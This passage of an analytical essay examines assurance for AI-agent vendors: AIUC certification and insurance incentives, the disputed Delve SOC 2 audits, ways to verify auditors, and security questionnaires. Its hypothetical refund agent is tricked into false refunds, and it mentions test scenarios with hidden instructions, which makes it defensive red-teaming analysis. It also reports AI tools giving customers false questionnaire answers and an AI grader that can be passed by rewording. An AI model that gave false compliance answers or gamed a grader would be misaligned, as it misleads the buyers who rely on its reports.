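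AIUC's founders reply that insurance corrects the conflict because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. Rune Kvist, the chief executive, told Goldman that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk." Trout, who works at AIUC, and colleagues argue that across the whole market, assurance providers have reputations to protect but no financial stake to match the risks they assess, whereas insurers pay when they misjudge a risk. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* similarly argues that verifiers chosen and paid by the largest AI developers have a reason to relax their standards, and that mandatory insurance would put insurers' own capital behind the assessment.

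The argument is good for a company that pays claims, but AIUC reportedly doesn't pay them. According to Mindgard, AIUC designs the insurance program and sets the prices, while licensed insurers such as Beazley issue the policies and pay the claims. AIUC earns a commission on each premium and possibly an extra commission if claims stay low.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the refund vendor pays a $40,000 premium, of which AIUC receives $6,000, plus a $2,000 bonus if the year goes well. If the agent then pays out $3 million in false refunds, the insurer bears most of that loss and AIUC loses its $2,000 bonus.

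AIUC would also lose standing with its insurer, which could raise prices or end the partnership. That risk is probably a stronger incentive than the bonus, and it gives AIUC more reason to be careful than an auditor who sells no insurance has. This incentive is still much weaker than the founders' reply suggests, and weaker still when a certified vendor never buys a policy.

### When many certified agents fail together

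The insurance argument matters most for correlated blind spots, because a flaw shared by many certified agents could produce many claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 certified agents, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a $1 million claim. If the failures are unrelated, the insurer pays about $10 million in a typical year and almost never more than $20 million. Now suppose the only danger is a single flaw shared by all 1,000 agents. Criminals have a 1% chance per year of discovering it, and if they do, every agent causes a $1 million claim. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

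The insurer's exposure to a shared flaw is therefore very large, and an insurer that understood this would have a strong reason to look for one. AIUC's incentive is different because it earns its full bonus in the 99 years out of 100 when the claims record is perfect. In the bad year it can lose only that one bonus, whether 50 agents fail or all 1,000 do. For AIUC, only the risk of losing the partnership grows with the size of the disaster.

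A shared flaw is a realistic worry. Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, so a defect at one of them could hit thousands of policyholders. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, reports that one of their co-authors, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, warned of "aggregated, systemic, correlated" losses. Some people in the industry think such warnings are overstated and point out that AIUC gains from demand for specialist cover. Trout and colleagues also say the danger is limited because each provider offers several families of models that fail in different ways, and most developers keep a backup with another provider.

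Insurers currently limit their exposure to correlated losses by excluding some shared failures, such as large outages at a model provider, and keeping policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues call these reasonable starting positions for a young market. They recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures at model providers for now, but want the industry to learn to cover them later. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a government backstop for correlated losses that private insurers cannot absorb.

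These exclusions are sensible for an insurer, but they weaken the reply to Zeltser and Korman. An insurer that does not pay when a model provider fails has less reason to make certified vendors prepare for such a failure. The refund vendor's clients could hold a certificate backed by insurance and still have no cover when the provider's update causes every refund agent to refund too much.

The case is different when the gap is in AIUC's own tests. If a fraudster's wording works on dozens of certified agents because no test scenario resembled it, an exclusion for provider failures might not apply, and the insurer would have to pay. So the incentive remains, at least for the insurer. The parties could still argue at length over whether the model or the vendor's safeguards were to blame, and Trout and colleagues warn that without good logs nobody could trace the error to its source.

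### The credit-rating precedent

Zeltser draws a comparison with credit rating agencies, which grade how likely bonds are to be repaid. Bond issuers paid for the grades, an arrangement known as issuer-pays, and Zeltser writes that this contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Mindgard and Why You Should Join make the same claim, but none of the three gives figures.

There is strong evidence that the ratings were far too high. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were eventually downgraded. This does not show how much of the error came from who paid the agencies. Their models also underestimated how many borrowers would default together if house prices fell nationwide. An agency with no conflict of interest could have made the same mistake, and investors everywhere would have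 shared it.

Both causes have counterparts in agent certification. The vendor pays for the certificate and its customers rely on it, much as bond issuers paid for ratings that investors relied on. And a certifier who tests agents one by one could underestimate how many would fail together, as the rating agencies did with mortgages.

AIUC differs from the rating agencies in some ways that favor it. A bank unhappy with one agency's rating could take its next bond to another, which gave the agencies a reason to please banks. A vendor that wants an AIUC-1 certificate has to pass AIUC's tests, so it cannot easily threaten to leave. That could change, since Mindgard expects competing standards, perhaps from the US standards agency NIST or from ISO. Vendors can already choose the firm that audits their documents, and Zeltser thinks competition for repeat business could affect how closely those firms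 check.

AIUC should also discover its mistakes sooner than the rating agencies did, provided that vendors report their losses. A bad mortgage bond could look sound for years, but an agent that pays false claims starts losing money immediately, and AIUC has to retest it within three months.

Kvist prefers a comparison with cars. "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies," he told Goldman. But in the American example that Trout and colleagues describe, insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and funded its crash ratings, so carmakers did not pay for their own. AIUC, by contrast, earns its income from the vendors it certifies, through certification fees and commissions on the policies they buy. The crash-test precedent supports having insurers pay to test AI agents, which would remove much of the conflict that Zeltser describes.

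### How a known set of tests creates a shared gap

Even if a certifier has no conflict of interest, vendors who know roughly what its tests contain will prepare for them. Mindgard advises companies to test continuously between the quarterly exams so that they "fail privately" first. This is good advice, but it also shows that engineers will fix what the tests look for, with AIUC's help, before anything else.

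Suppose there are 100 ways to trick a refund agent, and each of ten vendors has blocked a random 50 of them. A trick that works on one vendor's agent has about a 50% chance of working on another's. A certification scheme then introduces tests for 60 of the tricks. Every vendor blocks all 60 but, because this takes up most of its engineers' time, blocks only a random 5 of the other 40. Each agent now has 35 weaknesses instead of 50, so each client is safer individually. But all the weaknesses are among the same 40 tricks, so a trick that works on one certified agent has nearly a nine in ten chance of working on any other.

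These numbers are invented, and a real vendor might use what it learned from the tests to block unlisted tricks as well. After one failed test, requiring proof of purchase before every refund would stop dozens of tricks, while teaching the agent to reject the wording used in the test would stop only one. AIUC retests failed cases until they pass, and either repair could pass, so a client should ask what the vendor changed after each failure. Results on scenarios the vendor had never seen would be much better evidence than the final pass.

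AIUC reduces the gap by adding scenarios each quarter and using human testers. But it draws its scenarios from real incidents, so a new kind of fraud may enter the library only after it has cost somebody money. Hidden or rotating tests would make it harder for vendors to prepare too narrowly.

The flaw in the refund agent could fall into this gap. The scenario types Mindgard lists include hidden instructions, attempts to break the agent's rules, misuse of its tools and attempts to extract data. A shopper who describes a broken kettle that the shop never sold them is doing neither of the first two, and might not resemble the others. If no scenario covers an ordinary lie, the agent could pass every test and still pay the shopper. A client that split its orders between this vendor and a certified rival would gain little, because the rival's engineers prepared for the same tests.

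## Checking whether the audit behind a report was real

Reading a SOC 2 report closely is only worthwhile if an auditor did the work it describes. In March 2026, some customers of Delve, a startup that sells a compliance platform, accused it of supplying hundreds of reports for which nobody had done that work. Delve denies this. The dispute is the best-documented example of hundreds of attestations sharing one weak link, because the accusers could compare hundreds of reports with one another, which relying firms can almost never do.

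### What the leaked drafts contained

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar dropped out of MIT in 2023 to build Delve, which soon reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Its main selling point was speed. In late December 2025, an anonymous emailer told several hundred clients that a Delve spreadsheet with links to their draft audit reports was public. One client then investigated with others, and they published their findings under the pseudonym deepdelver (2026) in *Delve*, a long Substack post.

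Of the group's 575 files, 81 were ISO 27001 forms and 494 were draft SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type II. The group searched the drafts for odd phrases and found that 493 of the 494 contained a sentence stating that the infrastructure "comprises cloud architecture including database, networking devices, virtual servers, etc."

The Type II drafts were more troubling, because they contained the auditor's test results. All 259 stated that the auditor could not test the control on security incidents "because there no security incidents reported", with the same word missing. All 259 also stated that no key employee had changed roles and that no customer had left. Every draft listed cyber insurance as a control, but the result beside it was about incidents and did not mention insurance.

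Most of these results would look ordinary in a single report. But if nine in ten companies lose no customer during a three-month audit period, the chance that 259 unconnected companies would all lose none is about one in 700 billion.

Other details suggest that software assembled the drafts. Some contained the random keystrokes that programmers type as test data, such as "sdf" in place of a company name. Drafts for companies on different cloud providers had the same paragraphs with only the provider's name changed. One draft named the accounting firm Accorian on its cover, but the license number in the auditor's opinion belonged to another firm, Accorp.

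The most serious finding is that some drafts contained the auditor's opinion, tests and results before the clients had filled in their own parts. Delve highlighted those parts in yellow: a signature, a short description of the company, a network diagram and an organization chart. According to deepdelver, Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions before the clients had described their systems, and the auditors signed them without doing the work.

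The post also alleges that more than 99% of Delve's clients over the preceding six months used one of two firms, Accorp for SOC 2 reports and Gradient for ISO 27001 certificates, and that both are part of one operation. It doesn't give the counts behind the 99% figure, so this claim is weaker than the phrase matches, which anyone with the files can reproduce.

### What Delve disputes

Delve replied on 20 March, according to TechInformed. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* states that licensed auditors independently test the controls and that only they issue the final reports and opinions. Delve says it gives clients a draft to edit, using templates the auditors provide. It argues that overlap between reports is to be expected because most platforms offer a fixed set of controls that follows accepted standards. It describes the ready-made board meeting minutes as starting points for clients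 to revise.

Four days later Delve offered its customers free re-audits and penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break into a system. Kaushik then apologized to customers in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, writing that the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to." He said Delve was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards and halting any automation that touched audit work. He also called parts of the post fabricated and described the leak as a cyberattack by someone who had bought the product under false pretenses.

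Neither side disputes that the spreadsheet was Delve's, that it led to draft reports, or that Delve's drafts followed templates. Kaushik's account of the attack concerns how the accusers got the files and why they published them. His account matters if the accusers altered the files, but any client with its own copy could check that.

Delve and the group disagree about whether the auditors tested anything before they signed. Delve's defense explains the shared controls and some of the shared descriptions well. It explains the results less well, because an auditor can't know before looking that a company had no incidents. A draft might contain placeholder results that the auditor later replaces, so the finished reports are better evidence. The group compared one company's draft with its final report and found no difference except Accorp's digital signature. It says the same is true of the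 other companies in the spreadsheet, but shows only a few examples.

A relying firm can therefore treat it as established that hundreds of draft reports contained the same results. The claim that the auditors did no real work is still an allegation, but the evidence is strong enough that a client holding one of these reports should not rely on it without a new audit.

### What followed

Several Delve customers acted before the facts were settled. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x had announced moves to rival platforms. Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that had backed Delve, cut ties with it. Hackers also struck LiteLLM and Context AI, which had obtained certifications through Delve, according to TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident*, but a breach does not show that an audit was fake.

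IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may be liable for them. In *The Delve Scandal* (2026), written for the law firm Jackson Lewis, Lazzarotti adds that people who manage employee benefit plans under US law may breach their duty of prudence if they collect a SOC 2 report without evaluating it.

Hackers used the attack on LiteLLM to reach the data of people who had worked for Mercor. A class action, Deboni v. Mercor.io, followed on 1 April. The plaintiffs sued only Mercor, the company they had dealt with, and not LiteLLM or Delve, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki.

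While deepdelver accuses Delve of fraud, Kaushik attributes a "criminal origin" to the evidence. In May, Lazzarotti described the situation as still unfolding. State boards of accountancy license accounting firms, and the AICPA sets rules for its members, but neither licenses software companies, so any discipline from them would fall on the firms that signed the reports.

### Why no customer noticed

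There are good reasons to restrict who may read a SOC 2 report. The leaked drafts contained network diagrams and personal signatures, which would be useful to an attacker. But under this restriction a customer usually sees only one report from each vendor, and copying can be detected only by comparing reports from several vendors. The refund vendor's 100 clients would learn nothing by comparing their copies, because they all hold the same report.

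Delve's own clients also saw just one report each, but they had other clues. The company behind the deepdelver post accepted minutes for a board meeting that never took place and published a web page listing security measures it did not have. It kept quiet because it needed the report to win customers. A vendor's staff are often best placed to spot a bad audit, but they also have the most to lose by mentioning it.

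According to the group, quite a few large companies never opened the report, but others asked for the penetration test results or the latest risk assessment. The vendor could not give good answers, and several deals fell through. Those buyers protected themselves from one vendor, but they had no reason to suspect that the reports of hundreds of other vendors contained the same text. Buyers that walk away from a deal also rarely tell the vendor's other customers why.

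The public could have compared Delve's clients only through the web pages where clients listed their SOC 2 controls. The group found 322 of these pages, and 321 listed the same 51 controls. That alone would not have proved much, since Delve is right that platforms use fixed lists. The telling evidence was in the results, which were confidential.

### Does poor assurance cluster?

Two studies from outside information security suggest that bad audits are not randomly distributed, so a client that finds one may learn something about the auditor's other reports.

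Jere Francis and Paul Michas (2013), in *The Contagion Effect of Low-Quality Audits*, studied how local offices of accounting firms audited the financial statements of US companies. They counted an office as having a low-quality audit in a given year if at least one client had overstated its profits and later had to correct them downward. They then examined the office's other clients using abnormal accruals, a common measure of accounting quality. Abnormal accruals are the part of a company's reported profit that comes from accounting estimates and that a statistical model cannot explain by the company's circumstances.

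The other clients of those offices had worse scores than clients of offices with no such correction. The difference lasted for up to five years, and the same offices were also more likely to have new corrections during that time. So one bad audit was a warning about the auditor's other work.

It is less clear why. An office may have weak partners or poor training, or it may attract companies that want a lenient auditor. Either way, the office's other reports deserve more suspicion. Abnormal accruals are also a rough measure, since an unusual year can give an honest company a bad score.

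Finding one templated report can greatly reduce a reader's confidence in the auditor's other reports. Suppose that 5% of audit firms use a template for 80% of their SOC 2 reports, and that the other 95% do so for only 1%. If a client knows nothing about an auditor, the chance that a given report is a template is about 5%. After the client finds one templated report from that auditor, the chance that the next is also a template rises to about 65%. These percentages are invented, but a client that finds a bad report should clearly recheck every other report by the same firm.

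Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* examined which websites seek certificates, including the privacy seals that a company called TRUSTe sold for sites to display. Edelman checked about half a million popular sites against data from SiteAdvisor, a service whose software tested sites by downloading their programs and signing up with email addresses to see how much spam arrived. By these tests, 5.4% of the sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

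Edelman attributes this to TRUSTe doing little to check its applicants, and to doubtful sites having more to gain from a seal than sites people already trust. A stricter program from the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organization, did not show the same pattern. Nearly 95% of TRUSTe's sites still passed, so a seal was a poor signal but did not mean a site was untrustworthy. The US Federal Trade Commission later charged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised annual recheck more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013, and the company settled for $200,000 in 2014. Visitors could not have known, because a seal looks the same whether or not anyone has rechecked the site.

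Neither study measures SOC 2. Francis and Michas could identify failed audits from corrected accounts, which are public. No similar public sign exists when a SOC 2 report turns out to be wrong, so their method would be hard to repeat. Edelman's finding probably applies less to SOC 2 reports as a whole, since customers' contracts push both good and bad vendors to get one. It may apply to the choice of auditor, because a vendor with weak controls has the most to gain from an auditor who doesn't look, though a vendor with good controls may pick the same auditor because it is cheap. Lazzarotti says there is no way to tell how widespread the alleged practices are and suspects they are not the norm. The two studies make it reasonable to expect that bad SOC 2 reports cluster around certain auditors, but they don't show how many such auditors there are.

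### Verifying the auditor

The simplest check is to look up the accounting firm named in a SOC 2 report's opinion with the state board of accountancy that licenses it, which takes a few minutes. If the opinion also gives a license number, that number should belong to the firm on the cover. A client could have caught the mismatch in the Accorian draft this way if it had survived into the final report.

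The client should then contact the firm, using the details in the board's records, not those in the report, and ask whether it issued a report on this vendor for these dates. This catches a forged or altered report but not an auditor who signs whatever a platform supplies, because that auditor would truthfully confirm the signature.

Peer review gives some evidence about the quality of the work. Accounting firms that do this kind of work normally have another accounting firm review their practice every three years. The AICPA classifies SOC 2 examinations as "must select" engagements, so the reviewer has to include them in the sample if the firm does any. The reviewer reads working papers, interviews staff, and then gives the firm a pass, a pass with deficiencies or a fail.

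A client can search the AICPA's public file for an auditor's peer review result. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Rubbinaccio (2026) collected 24,041 peer review records and identified 261 firms that perform SOC 2 audits. His employer, Secureframe, sells a platform that competes with Delve, but anyone can check the records.

A failed review, or no record of one, is a good reason to ask the vendor for an explanation, though a new firm may not have reached its first review. A pass is weaker evidence, because the firm under review normally chooses and pays its reviewer, much as a vendor does with its auditor. A review from two years ago is also a poor guide to a firm that has since gone from 20 reports a year to 500.

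### Comparing reports from several vendors

In May 2026, the AICPA issued an alert warning peer reviewers that reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Reviewers should now find out how the audit firm uses platforms, whether its timetables are reasonable, and whether it adapts its work to each client. If the answers are worrying, the reviewer may select several SOC 2 engagements from different partners, often about five, and compare the reports with one another and with the previous year's.

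If several engagements have identical risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures, the peer reviewer may call them "nonconforming", meaning that the auditor did not follow professional standards in all material respects. This makes a deficiency in the firm's peer review more likely, and the firm may have to change its quality management or have outsiders review its finished work. The AICPA also planned, from June, to contact the leaders of peer reviews at firms that do SOC 2 work before those reviews began.

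Five reports is a sensible sample for catching a firm that copies nearly everything. If 80% of a firm's reports come from one template, five picked at random have a more than 99% chance of including at least two copies. If only 10% do, the chance falls to about 8%. A reviewer who takes one report from each partner will also not see two copies from the same careless partner. Last year's reports help here, because a partner who copies between clients may well copy between years.

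Relying firms can make the same comparison among the reports they already hold, without showing them to anyone outside. If Rubbinaccio's 261 audit firms shared the market equally, a relying firm with reports from 40 vendors would have about a 96% chance of holding at least two from the same auditor, while one with five reports would have about a 4% chance. The real chances are higher because large audit firms do most of the business, but a relying firm with few vendors will often have nothing to compare.

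Some similarity between reports is normal, and a client that objects to all of it will waste its own time and annoy good auditors.

| Part of the report | Similarity that is normal | Similarity that needs an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Much the same list for two small software companies on one platform | The same list for a payroll processor and an AI agent vendor |
| Description of the system | Standard paragraphs about a cloud provider | The same mistakes or odd sentences at unrelated companies |
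| Tests | The auditor's usual wording, and usual sample sizes for similar controls | The same sample sizes throughout for a company of 12 people and one of 900 |
| Results | "No exceptions noted" in most rows | The same unusual results, such as an identical set of controls that the auditor could not test |

The results are the most important part of two reports to compare, because they should depend on what the auditor found. A client can remove the company names and paste both sets of results into any document comparison tool. This works better than looking at the pages side by side. In the Delve drafts, longer names and larger logos pushed the text onto different pages, which hid how similar the drafts were.

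A report that shares template text with others may still rest on real testing. Lovable, an AI coding company, used Delve but had a different auditor, Prescient Assurance. The deepdelver group judged that the tests and conclusions in Lovable's report were specific to the company, although the system description contained the same template text as the other reports. The group concluded that the auditor was probably honest but had received poor material. A client with such a report could give the tests some weight and ask the vendor to correct the description.

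### Checking the timetable and the auditor's capacity

A Type II audit covers a period, so the client can compare the date the vendor hired the auditor, the period tested, and the date the auditor signed the report. If the refund vendor hired the auditor in May, the report could still cover the year to June, because an auditor can inspect older records. But the client should ask how the auditor tested controls that leave no record. The client should also ask for an explanation if the auditor signed two days after the period ended, since the auditor could hardly have sampled the final weeks by then.

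The auditor's capacity is harder to learn, but the Journal of Accountancy advises vendors to ask about a firm's size and capacity before hiring it, so the vendor should have an answer to pass on. Suppose the refund vendor's auditor has six people who each work 1,500 hours a year, and it signs 500 SOC 2 reports a year. That leaves 18 hours for each report. With 51 controls to test, as on the web pages of Delve's clients, each control would get about 21 minutes, even with no time spent on planning or writing. If the same team signed 60 reports, it would have 150 hours for each.

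Good software can legitimately reduce audit hours, so a low figure is a reason to ask what the auditor's staff do themselves. "The platform checks that" is a poor answer, because the auditor has to judge whether the platform's evidence is any good.

Price is another clue, when a vendor is willing to share it. One Delve client reports that the company cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 during negotiations, and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the testers, they would have earned $30 an hour, with nothing left for the auditors. The same client says it spent about four hours on SOC 2 plus two hours per employee, and later needed more than 200 hours to do the job properly. This is one angry customer's account, but a firm can ask any vendor how many hours its staff spent on the audit. Vendors can answer that easily, and few will have prepared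 for it.

A promise of success is another warning sign. Delve's sales staff told the same client that no customer had ever failed an audit. Accountants risk their independence if they take work from a platform that promises clients a favorable outcome, according to the Journal of Accountancy, and a firm can be liable for a third party's false claims if it endorses them.

### Looking for tests that fit any company

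A client with a single report can still look for rows that could have been written about any company. In the drafts, deepdelver found a test of confidentiality agreements with a sample of new contractors, although the company had no contractors. Another row confirmed that the board had members independent of management, although the board consisted of the founders. Such rows look fine to someone who knows nothing about the vendor, but a client can check many of them on the vendor's website or with one phone call.

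The categories listed in the management assertion, near the front of the report, should also match the categories tested. According to deepdelver, the assertion in every Type II report that went through Accorp covered all five categories of the Trust Services Criteria, but the tests covered only security. A client that read only the first pages would have thought all five had been tested.

For the refund vendor, it is useful to choose five rows at random and ask to see the records the auditor inspected. If the auditor reported examining approvals for 25 software changes, the vendor should be able to name the changes and show a few of the approvals with private details removed. An honest vendor can find this evidence within days because it already gave it to the auditor. The client should choose the rows itself, favoring ones that matter for refunds, such as changes to the agent's instructions.

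A generic report may still come from a real audit, since some auditors write dull reports and many small software companies work in much the same way. But if several of these checks turn up problems, the client should treat the vendor as having no SOC 2 report until another auditor redoes the work. Jeff Cook, an accountant on the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group, told the Journal of Accountancy that people should report an audit firm that breaks the standards to its state board. Reporting also helps the customers of every other vendor the firm audited, who are unlikely to hear of the problem otherwise.

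The client should run the same checks on the replacement auditor. After the leak, deepdelver alleges, Delve moved its ISO 27001 clients to another firm with no real presence in the country where it claimed to be based.

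## Getting evidence from security questionnaires

After reading the refund vendor's reports and certificates, a client will still have questions, such as whether anyone watches what the agent pays out. Clients usually ask these in a security questionnaire. Because the client chooses the questions, a questionnaire could give it information no other client has. In practice, many clients send a standard template, and the vendor sends back answers it wrote months earlier for someone else.

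### From the template to the score

Shared Assessments, a membership organization, publishes the Standardized Information Gathering (SIG) questionnaire. According to its *SIG EV Questionnaire*, the SIG covers 21 areas of risk, including artificial intelligence, and a corporate license costs $7,000 a year. The Cloud Security Alliance's equivalent is the Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ). The Alliance's *Cloud Controls Matrix and CAIQ v4.1* (2026) describes the CAIQ as a set of yes/no questions that go with a catalog of 207 controls. The current version has 283 questions, according to the Alliance's *The CSA Cloud Controls Matrix v4.1*.

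The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1*, released in June 2026, includes a sample question on whether the vendor reviews its audit policies every year. The refund vendor could truthfully answer yes while its agent issued refunds for kettles nobody had bought. The AI-CAIQ also has a section where vendors justify their answers and provide evidence, which is more useful to a client than the yes or no.

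A vendor with 100 clients has good reason to store its answers, since this saves time and keeps it from telling two clients different things. Zoom's *Shared Assessments Standardized Information Gathering (SIG) Questionnaire* offers commercial customers one completed SIG covering its meetings, webinars, phone and chat products. But stored answers go out of date. If the refund vendor wrote its answer about the AI model in June, every client that has received it since September has read about the wrong model. The 2026 edition of the SIG lets users lock the answers once a questionnaire is complete, according to Shared Assessments' *Coming Soon* (2025). That gives a client a fixed record of what the vendor told it, which would help in a dispute, but locked answers can still become outdated.

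To score the answers, the client has to decide which ones count as right, because the SIG templates come without correct answers, according to ServiceNow's *Using the SIG questionnaire for a risk assessment*. This takes thought for many questions about AI agents. For example, the client can't score "Can the agent issue refunds without human approval?" until it knows the maximum amount. A busy client will be tempted to give a point for every yes. Then a vendor that claims everything gets full marks, while one that admits it hasn't run a test attack on its agent since September loses a point and has to explain why.

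Time pressure makes this worse on both sides. The vendor's sales staff want the contract signed, and SecurityPal, which sells help with answering questionnaires, reports that sales staff often need several expedited at once. An engineer with one eight-hour day for 283 questions can spend about 100 seconds on each.

Customers often wait months for vendors to answer questionnaires. ProcessUnity's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments 2026* (2026) reports a Ponemon Institute survey of 1,465 people who work on vendor risk. Respondents said that on average 27% of their vendors never answer, and 60% said that vendors typically take four months or longer. ProcessUnity sells assessment software, so it has a commercial interest in reporting long delays. Still, a reviewer who has waited four months will probably welcome a complete questionnaire and may not look hard for reasons to send it back.

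### Whether the answers match reality

Cyentia Institute's *2024 State of Third-Party Risk Management* (2024) analyzes a survey of 112 security professionals. Only 4% of them (four or five people) were highly confident that questionnaire answers reflected vendors' actual security. RiskRecon, a Mastercard company, conducted the survey and sells security ratings of vendors as an alternative to questionnaires.

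An earlier edition, RiskRecon's *State of Third-Party Risk Management* (2020), found that 34% of respondents believed vendors' answers and 14% were confident that vendors met their security requirements. The two editions' questions differ too much to show whether trust has fallen. Of the 154 professionals surveyed in 2020, 81% said that at least three quarters of their vendors claimed perfect compliance, so the answers can't help clients tell those vendors apart.

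Neither survey checked answers against a vendor's systems, so both measure what reviewers believe, and reviewers could be too cynical. *Why Security Questionnaires Are a Familiar—but Ineffective—Norm for Assessing Risk* (2025), an opinion piece published by the Cloud Security Alliance, also argues that buyers have to take vendors at their word, but it gives no measurements.

Breach figures don't show whether questionnaires work either. In Cyentia's survey, 23% of firms reported a security incident involving a third party, while in ProcessUnity's, 90% reported at least one in the past year, with an average of 12. The two surveys must have counted very different things. ProcessUnity also found that 51% of organizations don't measure whether their assessments work, so those organizations could not say whether questionnaires have ever protected them.

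A yes on a security questionnaire may be weak evidence. Suppose that 60 of 100 vendors test their backups and say so, but 30 of the other 40 also say yes, because their policy requires testing or because the answer was in their library of stored answers. A client that receives a yes can be 67% sure that the vendor tests its backups, compared with 60% before it asked. If the client asks instead for the date and result of the last test, perhaps only 5 of the 40 would invent one, and a good reply makes the client 92% sure. A no is very reliable in both cases, since vendors rarely report failings they don't have. Reviewers short of time should therefore read the noes and partial answers first.

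### When AI writes the answers

Many vendors now use AI tools that fill in questionnaires from their policies and past answers. The best account of how this can go wrong comes from deepdelver, whose allegations of fake audits Delve denies. When large customers sent questionnaires, deepdelver's company put them into Delve's tool, which answered about 70% of the questions. Staff answered the rest with help from Claude.

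The tool based its answers on policies the company had adopted from Delve's templates. The company knew these policies were inaccurate but had no time to rewrite them. The policies described a 200-hour penetration test, regular practice at restoring backups, and software for managing employees' devices, so the tool's answers to customers stated that the company had all three. According to deepdelver, the company had none of them, and dozens of answers were wrong in the same way. Staff noticed the errors but did not correct them.

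The tool may have copied the policies perfectly, but someone had already made the mistake of treating a policy as proof of what the company did. Delve gave the same ready-made policies to its other clients, so the tool could have produced the same false answers for many vendors at once. A customer that asked two of those vendors the same question would have received matching replies and probably found this reassuring.

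AI tools also introduce errors that aren't in any policy. SecurityPal's *Everyone Measures AI Accuracy. We Measured What the Experts Did With It* (2026) describes a questionnaire that asked whether a service included any AI. The tool wrongly answered no, then answered no to 13 follow-up questions about AI security controls and what the vendor would do if the AI failed. It gave the first answer a confidence score of 72% and the next 13 a score of 90%. Across the whole questionnaire, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was only 0.15, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

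This is one questionnaire, and SecurityPal sells review by human experts. A reviewer who checked only answers below 80% confidence would have caught the first mistake here, and correcting it should have reopened the other 13. But with a correlation that low, the same rule would miss many errors elsewhere. Clients of the refund vendor would benefit from reading the first answer in each group of linked questions carefully, because a wrong no to "does the service use AI?" would remove the agent from the whole questionnaire.

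Outdated or incomplete answer libraries are another reason these tools get answers wrong, according to a March article by SecurityPal (2026). Customers' own question libraries also fill up with duplicates and inconsistent phrasing (*Semantic Labeling for Third-Party Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*, 2026), so a tool that receives an old question in new words may pick the wrong stored answer.

### When AI reads the answers

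Customers are automating their side too. In ProcessUnity's survey, 44% of organizations used AI in vendor assessments (19% fully and 25% partially).

Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, compared AI and human readers. They wrote an invented mid-sized technology company's answers to 18 security questions. Like real vendors' answers, these were mostly positive and admitted a few weaknesses. Five AI models from 2025, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1, each rated the risk in every answer five times on a scale from 0 to 10. Fifty people who worked in security or IT each rated the answers once on the same scale.

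People rated the answers' risk at 3.60 on average, compared with 1.94 for the models. The models' average was lower on all 18 answers, though they mostly agreed with people about which answers were riskier. The gap was wider for senior staff and specialists, who averaged 3.87. One answer described a penetration testing program with regular tests but gave no dates, results or name of a tester. People rated its risk at 3.3 on average, while the five models' ratings ranged from 0.8 to 2.8.

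Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate risk. But the company in the study is invented, so there is no real security to check the ratings against, and the study can't show whether the models' ratings or the people's were more accurate. Experienced people may have marked the answers down because they have seen vendors exaggerate, which could reflect good judgment or just habit. Newer models might also do better. Still, a client that replaces its reviewers with a model should expect fewer warnings unless it instructs the model to treat claims without evidence as suspect.

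The spread of the ratings matters as much as the average. The human ratings of a typical answer had a standard deviation of 2.44. If they followed a bell curve, about 8 of every 100 reviewers would rate the answer 7 or higher and presumably ask more questions. The models' ratings were consistent from one run to the next. If all 100 of the refund vendor's clients used the same model, they would probably all pass the same weak answer, whereas 100 tired human reviewers would probably include a few who objected. Different AI models also share some errors, so using several would help less than it seems.

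An AI model reviews questionnaire answers better when it has other documents to compare them with. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) tested AI reviews of assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. The reviews were usually coherent and useful, but they were weakest at judging whether an argument was complete enough, because the models didn't know what was in the accompanying documents. A client can give its model the vendor's SOC 2 report along with the questionnaire and ask it to find contradictions. If the vendor promises yearly simulated attacks on its agent in the questionnaire, but the report doesn't cover the agent, the client has reason to call the vendor.

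The Cloud Security Alliance's public registry includes an AI grader that scores a vendor's self-assessment, gives feedback on each control, and awards a badge to those that pass (Reavis, 2025, *Valid-AI-ted*). Reavis, who runs the Alliance, expects buyers to filter vendors by score. Members may resubmit as often as they like, and non-members up to ten times. Even the registry's audited AI level requires a questionnaire that has passed the grader, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*.

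Feedback is useful to a vendor that improves its controls in response, and a clear, complete questionnaire is better for buyers than a vague one. But the grader reads text, and rewriting a sentence is much easier than changing a system. If a weak vendor's answers have a 20% chance of passing on each attempt, the vendor has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, even if it learns nothing from the feedback. The Alliance also planned to share its detailed scoring rules with companies that sell compliance software, some of which may also sell tools that write the answers. The registry would then show a badge that one AI awarded to another AI's work, and buyers who filter by score would see only the vendors that pass. A client should therefore treat the badge only as evidence that the answers are well written.

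### Why the hundredth acceptance adds no evidence

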